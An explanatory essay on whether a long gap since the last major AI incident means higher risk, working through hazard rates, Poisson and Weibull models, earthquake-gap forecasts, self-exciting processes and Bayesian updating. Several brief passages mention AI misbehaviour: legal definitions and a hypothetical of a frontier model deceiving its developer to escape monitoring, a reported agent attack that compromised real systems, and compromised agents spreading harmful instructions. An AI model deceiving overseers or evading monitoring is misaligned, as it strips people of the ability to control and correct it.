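# Whether time since the last major AI incident indicates elevated risk

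## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI incident is commonly understood as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm, from copyright infringement to death. Serious incidents are rare enough that long gaps separate them. Some people think a long gap means the next disaster is overdue, while others take it as proof that the systems are safe. These views conflict, and both may be wrong. The tools for settling the question began in actuarial science and statistics as a way to model human mortality, and reliability engineers adopted them in the mid-twentieth century to describe the lifetimes of machines, according to IEEE's reference page *Hazard Function*.

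One person can hold both views at once. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) forecast a security catastrophe within a year involving coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code on a user's own machine. "I think we're due a Challenger disaster," he said, meaning the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Yet he also said that he lets the agents do almost anything on his computer and, when the computer survives, thinks "oh, it's fine". He admits that he makes some version of this prediction every six months and that it has failed each time. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* relays reporting by The Economist that the heads of AI companies fear a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl is only a matter of time. That is a weaker claim than "due", because an event with a fixed chance every year will happen eventually,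 but it may be no more likely now than it was a year ago.

The word "due" runs together three questions that need separate answers.

- Does the passing of time itself raise the hazard, as miles of driving wear down a brake pad? If so, the hazard shows duration dependence, and the elapsed interval (the time since the last event) matters in its own right.
- Does a quiet spell tell us something about a rate that nobody knows? Here the world stays as it was and only the estimate moves. It moves downwards, which is the opposite of "overdue".
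- Has the rate changed for some other reason, such as more capable systems, heavier use or better safeguards? Then the date on the calendar matters and the date of the last incident does not.

Someone could consistently believe that the passage of time doesn't itself change the risk of a major incident, that three years without one should slightly lower our estimate of the rate, and that the true rate has tripled anyway because people now let AI systems run unattended. Willison thinks the risk grows during a quiet period because users become careless when nothing has gone wrong yet. That would be duration dependence caused by users' behavior, and only evidence about their behavior can show whether it is real.

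### Hazard rate, survival and the Poisson process

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Electropedia, the online edition of the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, has the exact version: take the probability of a failure between time t and a slightly later time t + Δt, given no failure before t, divide it by Δt, and let Δt shrink towards zero. In symbols,

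h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

where f(t) is the probability density of the event at time t, seen from the start, and S(t) is the survival probability, the chance of getting as far as t with no event. The division is easy to skip over, and a good deal of loose talk about overdue disasters skips it. Few of the people born in a given year die at the age of 100, because few live that long, so f is small at 100. Among those who do reach 100, many die within the year, so h is large. Anyone who looks back on a quiet spell and asks about the next twelve months is asking about h.

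Survival follows from the hazard. Add up the hazard from time zero to time t, call the total H(t), and

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

A high hazard for a short time and a low hazard for a long time can therefore leave the same chance of escaping harm.

The simplest model of rare events is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a rate λ. The textbook chapter *Basic Concepts of the Poisson Process* sets three conditions for it. The count starts at zero, the counts in stretches of time that do not overlap are independent, and the number of events in any stretch of length t follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt. From these it follows that

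P(no event in time t) = e^(−λt).

Suppose major incidents arrive at an average rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The chance of a year with none is e^(−0.2), about 82%, so the chance of at least one in the next year is 1 − e^(−0.2), about 18%. This is slightly below 20% because the rate counts events, and just under 2% of years would contain two or more. Over five years, the chance of at least one rises to 63%. The other 37% of five-year periods contain none, so a gap as long as the average is ordinary. Under this model, the chance of an incident in the next year stays at 18% however long the gap has already lasted. In one exercise in the chapter, an observer begins watching at time 10 and then learns that the last event came at time 9, which doesn't change the expected wait for the next event.

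This model is a reasonable starting point for AI incidents. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the instructor notes that the sum of many small independent streams of events tends to be close to a Poisson process, even when the separate streams are not. AI incidents seem to fit this description because they come from many deployments, run by different firms for different users. But it is doubtful that these streams are independent, since many products run on the same few models and one flaw can surface in all of them in the same week.

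Time is also not always the right thing to divide by. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur: flights, reactor-years, hours of AI agent operation. If r is the number of events per unit of activity and E the amount of activity in a year, then

λ = r × E.

Suppose engineers run ten components for a combined 7,502 hours and see six failures. The failure rate is about 0.0008 per hour, or 800 per million hours, however many weeks the test took. Aviation similarly measures risk by use. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* reports that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. If people now fly more miles, deaths per year have fallen by less. For AI, a year in which agents ran for a billion hours without serious harm is far better evidence about r than a year in which they ran for a thousand, even though both add the same number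 of days since the last disaster.

### What counts as major

Using any of these formulas requires first deciding which events count as incidents. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post by outside contributors on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organization of mostly rich democracies), recommends measuring the mean time between failures for AI systems, provided that incidents are defined and failure data exist. The post allows any underperformance against a system's intended function to count as a failure. By that standard, a wrong answer from a chatbot is a failure, so the time since the last failure of a popular chatbot is probably never more than a few seconds.

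Governments have set higher thresholds, which differ from one another. The OECD defines its terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), and the European Union does so in Article 3(49) of its AI Act, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance on reporting. California's definitions are in *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law for developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

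| Term | What qualifies | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard (Perset and Aranda) | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, near misses included | No |
| AI incident (Perset and Aranda) | Injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes |
| Serious AI incident (Perset and Aranda) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious violation of rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes |
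| Serious incident, EU AI Act (European Commission) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, though for rights a breach of the legal duty is enough |
| Critical safety incident (State of California) | Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Not in the case of deception |

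Perset and Aranda place the AI disaster above the serious incident and define it as an event that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. California defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident in which a frontier model does one of a few listed things and more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The listed things include giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction and evading the developer's control.

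The EU wording closely resembles the OECD's because Perset and Aranda aligned theirs with the draft of the Act, but the differences still matter for counting incidents. The Act counts any infringement of rights obligations, not only serious ones. The Commission's draft guidance also defines "serious harm" to health fairly broadly. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), it includes temporary impairment of a bodily function and conditions that prolong a hospital stay. Lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) complain that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague. The guidance covers only high-risk AI systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

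The EU and California definitions each cover events that the other excludes, so the definitions can't be ranked from broadest to narrowest. Suppose a diagnostic system misreads a scan and the patient spends an extra week in hospital. On the Commission's draft reading, that is a serious incident. In California it would not be reportable, because nobody stole model weights or lost control of a frontier model. Suppose instead that a frontier model, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to escape monitoring and harms no one. California's law would treat that as a critical safety incident if it materially raised catastrophic risk. Perset and Aranda would call it a hazard. Under the EU Act's wording, it would be a serious incident only if one of the listed harms followed.

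Industries also define these terms differently. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" involves only a substantially higher risk of an accident. The AI Incident Database gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them first. An aviation incident is therefore roughly what the OECD calls a hazard, so comparing "incident rates" between aviation and AI can mislead because the rates may count different things. Globaia's *Already Happening* classifies the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an incident rather than a hazard in OECD terms, because the agents compromised real systems.

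Raising the threshold for what counts as a major incident lowers the rate. *Merging and Splitting Poisson Processes* shows that if incidents follow a Poisson process with rate λ, and each has probability p of being major independently of the others, then major incidents follow a Poisson process with rate λp. For example, if there are 20 incidents a year and one in a hundred is major, the average gap is about 18 days between incidents and five years between major ones. A long interval may therefore reflect only a high threshold, and an advocate who is free to choose the threshold after the fact can produce almost any interval.

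A high threshold for "major" also leaves few events from which to estimate the rate. Ten years at these rates would produce about 200 incidents, enough to estimate their rate to within roughly 7%, but only about two major ones, with an error of some 70%. Roughly one decade in seven would have no major incidents. If none has ever occurred, the analyst has to choose a date from which to measure the elapsed time. Counting small incidents and multiplying by p gets around the shortage of major ones, as long as p stays constant. If systems become able to do more damage when they fail, p rises, and major incidents can become more frequent even while the count of small ones stays flat.

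The threshold for counting an incident can also shift unintentionally. The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under what its editors call adaptive criteria, a set of rules that grows as new cases come in. This approach is reasonable in a field with no agreed definition of AI, but it means that early and recent incidents may not have met the same test.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

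Most official definitions cover both misuse and malfunction, which are quite different kinds of event. Perset and Aranda include intentional misuse in the "use" of an AI system. California's legislators wrote of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The European Commission's draft guidance covers harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. This is sensible for a regulator who wants to hear about all harm, but it is better to keep the two separate when estimating a hazard, at least until the last step.

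An accident causes harm that nobody wanted. How often accidents happen depends on how much the systems run, how often they fail and how good the safeguards are. Misuse requires a person with a motive, and its rate depends on how many such people there are, what the systems let them do and how likely they are to get caught. Unlike a faulty component, an attacker can also choose when to act and may wait for a defence to lapse. An attack that AI agents carry out without any person wanting it counts as an accident, even though it resembles a crime, because the developer's control over the system failed.

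Two independent Poisson processes combine into one whose rate is the sum of theirs:

λ = λ(accident) + λ(misuse).

The 0.2 major incidents a year in the earlier example might consist of 0.15 accidents and 0.05 acts of misuse. The chance of at least one accident in the next year is then 13.9%, and the chance of at least one act of misuse is 4.9%. The rates add exactly, but the chance of at least one incident of either kind is 18.1%, slightly less than the sum of the two percentages, because both kinds can happen in the same year. If a new model makes some attack much easier and misuse quadruples to 0.2 a year while accidents stay at 0.15, the total rate rises to 0.35 and the yearly chance of a major incident rises to about 30%. A long period without accidents would not have helped predict this increase.

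Each of the two kinds of event also has its own time since the last occurrence. When a criminal uses an AI system to do serious damage, the count of days since the last major incident resets to zero, but the time since the last accident does not reset, and the accident hazard does not necessarily change.

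## Theory: when elapsed time changes the hazard and when it does not

Whether a long gap makes the next incident more likely depends on what produces the incidents. If they arrive at random at a steady rate, the length of the gap makes no difference. If something wears out or builds up between incidents, the hazard rises as the gap lengthens. If one incident tends to set off others, the hazard is highest right after an incident and then falls. Statisticians have a model for each case, and seismologists and cyber insurers have applied some of them to data. These models assume the rate is known, so they don't cover how a quiet period should change an estimate of an unknown rate.

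### Constant rate

In a Poisson process with a constant rate λ, the chance of getting through a time t with no event is e^(−λt). Suppose that s years have already passed quietly, and let T be the time of the next event, counted from the last one. The chance of a further t quiet years is then

P(T > s + t | T > s) = e^(−λ(s + t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt).

If the gaps between AI disasters follow an exponential distribution, the chance of going another t years without one does not depend on s, the number of years already waited. Statisticians call this property memorylessness, and among continuous distributions only the exponential has it. If past waiting never matters, then S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t) for every s and t, where S(t) is the chance that a gap lasts longer than t years. The chance of surviving two years is then the square of the chance of surviving one, the chance of surviving six months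 is the square root of that one-year chance, and so on for every other length of time. Only an exponential curve fits all these values. So anyone who says that an AI disaster is overdue is claiming that the gaps do not follow an exponential distribution, and it is fair to ask why they wouldn't.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a memoryless process will make up for a run of luck. A roulette player who has just seen ten reds bets on black because eleven reds in a row are unlikely, even though ten of the eleven have already happened. It is easy to make the same mistake with incidents. If they occur at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of a quiet year is 82%, even after ten quiet years. An incident can seem due by then because eleven quiet years in a row have only an 11.1% chance. But the first ten had only a 13.5% chance themselves, and dividing 11.1 by 13.5 gives the same 82%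 for the eleventh.

Disaster can be nearly unavoidable even when the hazard is constant. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in some systems if people run them for long enough. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads quickly to the rest. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, extend his theory of "normal accidents" to AI and conclude that it is "only a matter of time before one occurs".

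That conclusion, like the AI executives' fear of a Chernobyl, doesn't require the hazard to rise. At a constant 0.2 incidents a year, the chance of at least one is 86% over ten years, 98% over twenty and 99.8% over thirty. The mechanism that Bianchi and colleagues take from Perrow even suggests a constant rate. On this account, most accidents happen when several trivial faults, each harmless alone, coincide. If an accident requires three separate faults on the same day, and each is present on one day in twelve, independently of the others and of the day before, then all three coincide on average once in 1,728 days, or a little under five years. The chance of an accident is the same every day, however long it has been since the last one.

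If broken safeguards go unnoticed, the system loses its protections one by one, and the hazard rises until someone repairs them. Normal accident theory therefore supports the idea of an overdue accident only if we also assume that hidden faults accumulate.

Bianchi and colleagues think the danger is growing. They expect AI systems to become more complex and more tightly coupled, and they point out that a faster model with the same error rate makes more errors in the same time. Both are reasons for the rate of disasters to rise over the years, but they would apply equally if a disaster had happened yesterday.

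An event can be certain to happen eventually even if its hazard falls forever, provided the total hazard H(t) grows without limit. But if the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and halves every year, the total never exceeds 0.29, and the chance that the event ever happens is only 25%. It would then be false to say that the event is "only a matter of time". Someone who says this about AI is therefore making an engineering assumption, which may well be right, that safety will not improve that fast.

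### Hazards that rise or fall with age

The Weibull distribution, which the Swedish mathematician Waloddi Weibull described in 1939, lets the hazard rise, fall or stay level according to a single number, the shape k. Its hazard is

h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1)

where η sets the time scale. With k above 1, the exponent is positive and the hazard rises with time. With k below 1 it falls. With k equal to 1 the time drops out, and what remains is the constant rate 1/η.

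If three technologies each have a major incident every five years on average, η is 5.64 years for the one with k = 2, 5 years for the one with k = 1 and 2.5 years for the one with k = 0.5.

| Shape | Hazard per year at year 1 | At year 5 | At year 10 | Chance of an incident in the year after ten quiet ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 48% |
| k = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 18% |
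| k = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 9% |

After ten quiet years, the first technology is about five times as likely as the third to have an incident within twelve months, although both have the same average gap. Knowing that the average gap is about five years is therefore not enough to tell whether a ten-year gap is worrying or reassuring. The long gap is also weak evidence against k = 2, because the chance of a gap that long is only 4% with k = 2, compared with 13.5% in both other cases. This evidence gets stronger as the gap continues, so there is more and more reason to doubt the model that says an incident is overdue.

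For many manufactured products, the hazard falls early in life and rises late, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. The failure rate starts high because some units leave the factory with defects, and it falls as those units fail. It then stays flat for a long time, with failures occurring at random, and climbs again as parts wear out. Some manufacturers run their products for a while before shipping them so that the early failures happen in the factory.

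The time axis of a bathtub curve is the age of one unit, which can differ greatly from the time since the last failure anywhere in the industry. Suppose a city has a thousand lifts, each of which becomes steadily more dangerous until someone overhauls it, and the overhauls fall on scattered dates. A failure in one lift leads to the repair of that lift but leaves the other 999 as worn as they were. Failures across the city will therefore arrive at a nearly constant rate, and the number of days since the last one will barely help predict whether a lift will fail tomorrow. So even where wear is real, the time since the industry's last failure may be the wrong measure.

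### Earthquakes and the meaning of "overdue"

Earthquakes are the strongest case for saying that a disaster is overdue, because measurable strain builds up between them. According to the theory of elastic rebound, the plates of the earth's crust move steadily, but the rock along a fault sticks. It bends and stores strain until the fault slips and releases it, and then strain starts to build again. If strain built up at a steady rate, the fault's strength stayed fixed and each slip released a similar amount, large earthquakes would come at fairly regular intervals. The hazard would be close to zero just after one and would rise from then on. Statisticians call a process that starts afresh after every event a renewal process.

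In *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003) distinguish the claim that earthquakes release stored strain, which they accept, from the claim that earthquakes therefore recur on a rough schedule. The geologist Harry Fielding Reid made both claims in 1910, but he left the second out of his paper on elastic rebound the following year.

Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in California, looked like the ideal place to test whether earthquakes recur on a schedule. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) lists earthquakes of about magnitude 6 there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, with an average gap of 21.9 years. The seismic records of the later ones were strikingly similar. In both 1934 and 1966, a foreshock came 17 minutes before the main earthquake, and the two foreshocks were the same size.

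The 1934 earthquake came a decade ahead of the pattern. Bakun and Lindh explained this by supposing that the fault must fail once the strain reaches a fixed limit, but that a smaller shock nearby can occasionally set it off sooner, so an earthquake could be early but never late. They left 1934 out, fitted a straight line to the other dates and predicted the next earthquake for January 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years either side. USGS, the federal agency where both men worked, describes the forecast as unusually precise and confident. A national council of experts endorsed it, and scientists covered the area with instruments.

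An earthquake of magnitude 6 did not strike near Parkfield until September 2004, more than a decade after the forecast window had closed. CISN, California's network of earthquake monitors, writes that the timing of the forecast "clearly failed". Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the forecast failed in more than its timing, because the earthquake also differed in character from the one forecast. They add that a simple model without any schedule would have led people to expect something like it.

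A memoryless process with an average gap of 21.9 years has about a one-in-three chance of producing an earthquake in a nine-year window and a 17% chance of a gap as long as the 38 years from 1966 to 2004, so neither outcome would be surprising. The forecast was wrong mostly because it was overconfident. The five gaps ranged from 12 to 32 years, with a standard deviation of about seven, and a forecast that used all of them would have needed a far wider interval.

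One fault proves little either way, so the larger tests pooled many faults. In 1979 a group of seismologists led by McCann mapped zones around the Pacific rim and graded them by their potential for large earthquakes. According to the seismic gap hypothesis, the zones that had gone longest without a large earthquake were the most dangerous. Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, compared the map with the locations of the next ten years of earthquakes, which included more than 40 of magnitude 7 or above. The zones that had been quiet for decades stayed relatively quiet, while places with recent earthquakes had a higher hazard than usual. They rejected the hypothesis with high confidence.

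Rong and colleagues repeated the test with twenty years of data. The 1979 map had 125 zones, 17 of them colored red for the highest earthquake potential. About 48% of the lower-risk orange and green zones had at least one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in that time. Only four or five of the 17 red zones did, depending on the earthquake catalogue. If red zones had been even one and a half times as likely as the others to have such an earthquake, the probability of so few having one would have been about 3 in 10,000.

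Defenders of the map objected that it was meant for earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above. With that threshold the probability was 2%, still low enough to count against the hypothesis. The opposite claim, that long-quiet zones are safer, has weaker support. Red zones had significantly fewer earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, but for the larger ones the difference could have been due to chance.

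Nishenko later gave each of about 100 zones a probability of an earthquake, based on the zone's usual interval and the time already elapsed. Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, tested this forecast on its first five years, and Rong and colleagues tested it on the first ten. The forecast implied that more than 17 zones would have their expected earthquake within ten years, but only five did. A Poisson model, which based its rates on where earthquakes had recently occurred and ignored the time since the last one, implied 3.3, and chance could explain the difference between that and five.

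Rong and colleagues suggest several reasons why a sound physical theory forecast so badly. Small earthquakes and slow slippage that nobody feels release some of the strain, and distant earthquakes add to it or reduce it. Forecasters also assumed that each zone has a characteristic size of earthquake, and if the true size is larger, the true interval is longer. Some seismologists still defend forecasting from gaps and count the great Kamchatka earthquake of 2025 as a success. But one earthquake inside a gap is weak evidence, because many large earthquakes have struck inside known gaps and many outside them, as Jackson and Kagan (2011) note in *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps*. They call the simple versions of the theory "no longer tenable" and complain that nobody has stated the modified ones in a form that others can rigorously test.

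I take two things to be fairly secure here.

The time since the last large earthquake has been a poor guide to when the next one will happen, even though strain does build up on faults. Anyone who calls an AI disaster overdue has much less evidence, because nobody has measured what is supposed to be building up.

### Events that set off other events

Earthquakes also point towards a different model, in which a recent disaster does not make a region safe. Rong and colleagues report that when Kagan and Jackson looked at pairs of very large earthquakes near each other, the most common time between them was close to zero.

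In a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The usual form is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over all past events and tᵢ is the time of event i. The background rate μ produces events that nothing earlier has triggered. Each event adds α to the rate, and the addition fades at a speed set by β.

With μ = 0.2, α = 2 and β = 4, all per year, a major incident after a long quiet period raises the rate from 0.2 to 2.2 a year. If no other incident follows, the rate falls to 0.2 + 2e^(−2), or 0.47, after six months, 0.24 after a year, and almost exactly 0.2 after two years. The chance of at least one more incident in the first twelve months is about 50%. If that year passes without one, the chance for the next twelve months is 19%.

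Here the hazard falls during a quiet spell only until the effect of the last incident has faded. It then stays at the background rate, so it is no lower in the tenth quiet year than in the third, even if it fell throughout the first two.

The ratio α/β, here 0.5, is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. Those events can trigger others, so each background event leads on average to two events, including itself, and the long-run rate is 0.4 a year, twice the background rate. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, which requires α to be smaller than β. If each event triggered one or more others on average, the process would never settle to a steady rate.

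Of the events to which researchers have fitted Hawkes models, cyberattacks are the most similar to AI incidents. Contagion between firms is a plausible mechanism. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) treats an attack like an epidemic in which infected firms pass malware to others until they recover or secure their systems, and applies this approach to the LockBit ransomware attacks of 2024. Callegaro and colleagues cite earlier work on American data breaches in which Hawkes models described the pattern more realistically than Poisson models.

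Attacks can come in bursts without causing one another, however. When someone publishes a flaw in widely used software, many criminals may exploit it in the same week without learning from each other. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes an alternative, the Cox process, in which outside conditions push a random rate up and down. The paper notes that this also produces busy and quiet periods, so clustering alone can't show that one attack leads to another.

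Ignoring outside causes can produce a large error. In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) simulated cyberattacks in which each attack triggered 0.71 others on average and newly published vulnerabilities also raised the attack rate. When they estimated the first number from the simulated data, a model that included the vulnerabilities gave 0.69. A standard Hawkes model, which left them out, gave 1.04, which would mean that attacks keep multiplying without end. On real attack data, a better choice of vulnerability database nearly halved the estimated share of clustering due to contagion.

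How much past events raise the hazard can also depend on the time scale. Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, studied 251 million alerts from intrusion-detection software on an American public university's network. On a random 1% of the data, a Hawkes model fitted best of the three they compared. On the full data, the excitation was substantially weaker, and the alerts looked more like a Poisson process whose rate drifts smoothly. When they grouped the alerts into intervals of one to fifteen minutes, excitation was strongest at one or two minutes and weakened quickly at longer intervals.

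This is weak evidence about disasters. An alert is usually a probe or a false alarm, and fifteen minutes is very short compared with the months or years between major incidents. The small sample also showed more excitation than the whole, which is odd because random sampling normally blurs clusters. That result may owe something to how the researchers drew the sample or fitted the models. Still, the study is a useful warning against applying an α and β fitted at one scale to another. A burst of attacks within a minute doesn't imply that a major AI incident this month makes another one likely next month.

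### Which mechanisms could AI have?

A constant incident rate requires the weakest assumptions: many separate deployments, small faults that occasionally coincide, and safeguards that neither decay nor improve because there has been no recent incident. The first two assumptions seem realistic for AI.

Wear is harder to find in AI models, because a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change with age. The model's fit with its surroundings does worsen, as other software changes and people use the system in ways its developers never tested. The early part of the bathtub curve, where the hazard falls with age, looks more relevant. A new model may have flaws that users discover within weeks and developers then fix. But this decline would start over with each release, so two years without a major incident under one model would be weak evidence about the first month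 of its successor. A developer that releases a new model every few months may never leave the steep early part of the curve.

An AI disaster could be overdue, as people once thought earthquakes could be, only if something that makes disasters more likely built up during quiet periods and was released when one happened. Candidates include AI-written code that nobody has reviewed, permissions that users grant to agents and never withdraw, and complacency. If unreviewed code piles up at the same pace whether or not disasters happen, the hazard rises over time, but it is just as high the day after a disaster as the day before. An incident would bring the hazard back down only if it made people go back and fix these problems. That would probably happen at the firm that suffered the incident and perhaps at a few others, while the rest carried on as before.

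Self-excitation seems more plausible for misuse than for accidents. A successful attack shows other people that the method works, and it can yield passwords or model weights to use in the next one. Accidents could also spread if a compromised agent passes harmful instructions to other agents. But when the same flaw surfaces in several products because they run on the same model, the incidents share a cause and don't trigger one another. The release of a new model could cause a cluster of incidents, as published vulnerabilities do in cyberattacks, and an analyst who didn't account for the release would mistake the cluster for contagion.

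Incidents also provoke a response that reduces risk. Boumezoued and colleagues add a second phase to their model, in which defenders patch the flaws, lowering both the background rate of attacks and the lingering effect of past ones. They explored the size of that reduction through scenarios rather than estimating it from data. On net, the weeks after a major AI incident might be unusually dangerous because of imitators, or unusually safe because developers have switched systems off.

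The record of major AI incidents is far too short to choose between these models by fitting curves. If we had watched for 25 years, seen five complete gaps, and estimated a Weibull shape of k = 2, which means a steeply rising hazard, the standard error would be about 0.7, so a constant rate (k = 1) would still be within the margin of error. Seismologists had the same trouble with single faults. Rong and colleagues point out that large earthquakes are too infrequent in a region such as California to test whether a long quiet spell raises the hazard, and that the test became possible only because the forecasts covered the whole Pacific rim. An equivalent test for AI would follow many firms or products separately, record when each last had a serious failure, and check whether those with the longest quiet spells fail more often.

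## Theory: what a quiet interval reveals about an unknown rate

In a memoryless process, a quiet spell should change people's estimate of the chance of an incident, though not the chance itself. Nobody knows the rate of major AI incidents. If the rate is stable, ten quiet years are better evidence that it is low than one quiet year, because a high rate would probably have produced an incident by then.

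Suppose the incident rate is either 0.05 or 0.5 a year, and an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. Her estimate is their average, 0.275. Five years then pass without an incident. The chance of that is 78% at the low rate and 8% at the high one, so she should now be about 90% confident in the low rate. Her estimate falls to 0.093 a year, although the true rate has not changed.

The estimate falls in this way whatever she believed at first. If E(λ) is her average estimate after T quiet years, and Var(λ) is the variance of her beliefs about the rate, then

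dE(λ)/dT = −Var(λ).

If the incident rate is stable, a quiet spell never raises a person's estimate of it, because the estimate falls at a speed set by the variance of their beliefs about the rate, and a variance can't be negative. The estimate falls fastest for people who are least sure of the rate and doesn't change for someone who knows it, whose variance is zero. Anyone who grows more worried as the calm continues must therefore believe that the rate is not stable.

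### Updating the estimate

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, set out a standard way to do this calculation when the rate could be any positive number. Nuclear engineers use the same model for reactor accidents. The observer describes her beliefs with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. Roughly speaking, she reasons as if she had already seen a incidents in b years. If she then sees n incidents in T years, Bayes' theorem gives another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + T in place of b. Her new estimate is

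E(λ) = (a + n) / (b + T).

With a = 1 and b = 5 years, her estimate starts at 0.20 incidents a year. After five quiet years, it falls to 1/10, or 0.10. If an incident happens the next day, it returns to 2/10, or 0.20.

The chance of a further t years without an incident is

((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a + n).

She therefore puts the chance of an incident within twelve months at 16.7% at the start, 9.1% after the five quiet years and 17.4% after the incident. The incident nearly doubles her estimate, although the systems have not changed. A sudden rise in concern after a disaster can be reasonable even if the disaster does not make another one more likely.

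How much a quiet interval changes the estimated rate depends on how much evidence the estimate was based on. Three observers might all start with an estimate of 0.20 incidents a year, one with almost no data and another with the equivalent of fifty years of it.

| Starting belief | At the start | After five quiet years | If an incident then happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2, b = 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
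| a = 1, b = 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a = 10, b = 50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

All three observers end with the estimates they started with, because they expected one incident in five years and one occurred. Five quiet years led the first observer to cut her estimate by a factor of six, and a single incident then reversed the entire cut. The third observer's estimate barely moved. People who disagree about whether a quiet spell is reassuring may simply disagree about how much they knew beforehand.

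Quiet years also bring differing estimates closer together, but slowly. If one person initially estimates 0.5 incidents a year (a = 1, b = 2) and another estimates 0.02 (a = 1, b = 50), their estimates after five quiet years are 0.14 and 0.018. The gap has narrowed from a factor of 25 to a factor of about eight.

### The rule of three

An analyst who would rather not choose a starting belief can ask which rates a quiet spell rules out. At a rate λ, the chance of T years with no incident is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for the rate gives

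e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T = 2.996 / T ≈ 3/T.

If no incident has occurred for a time T, the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate is 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, a quiet spell that long would have had less than a 5% chance.

After ten quiet years, the upper bound on the rate is therefore 0.3 a year, or one major incident every three years and four months. After five quiet years, it is 0.6 a year. Lowering the bound to one incident a century would take 300 quiet years.

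A rate of 0.003 would fit ten quiet years much better than the bound of 0.3 does, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. The 95% is also not the probability that the rate lies below the bound, because calculating that probability requires a starting belief. The observer with a = 1 and b = 5 has a starting belief equivalent to another five quiet years, so after ten quiet years she puts a 95% probability on the rate being below 0.2.

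### Even odds of the same again

Littlewood and Strigini asked whether testing could ever show that software was safe enough for an airliner. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. That requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime.

They considered an observer who knows nothing about the software and treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours of testing without a failure, her beliefs about the rate follow the density T e^(−λT). To find the chance of another t hours without failure, multiply that density by e^(−λt) and add up over all rates. The result is

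P(another t hours without failure) = T / (T + t).

When t equals T, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has even odds of running for another thousand without failing. To have even odds of surviving a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, about 114,000 years on a single machine.

For AI, three years without a major incident would support a 75% chance of one more year without one, a 50% chance of three more and a 23% chance of ten more. These modest claims rest on a starting belief that a thousand major incidents a year is as plausible as one. Hardly anyone thinks this, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the belief "rather unrealistic".

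A better-informed observer has the same problem. Someone who is confident after a short quiet spell was probably almost as confident before it. Suppose engineers want even odds that their software will run for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who ends up with even odds must have started with nearly even odds. In their example with the weakest starting belief, the observer gave the software a 46% chance before testing, and the thousand hours raised it to 50%.

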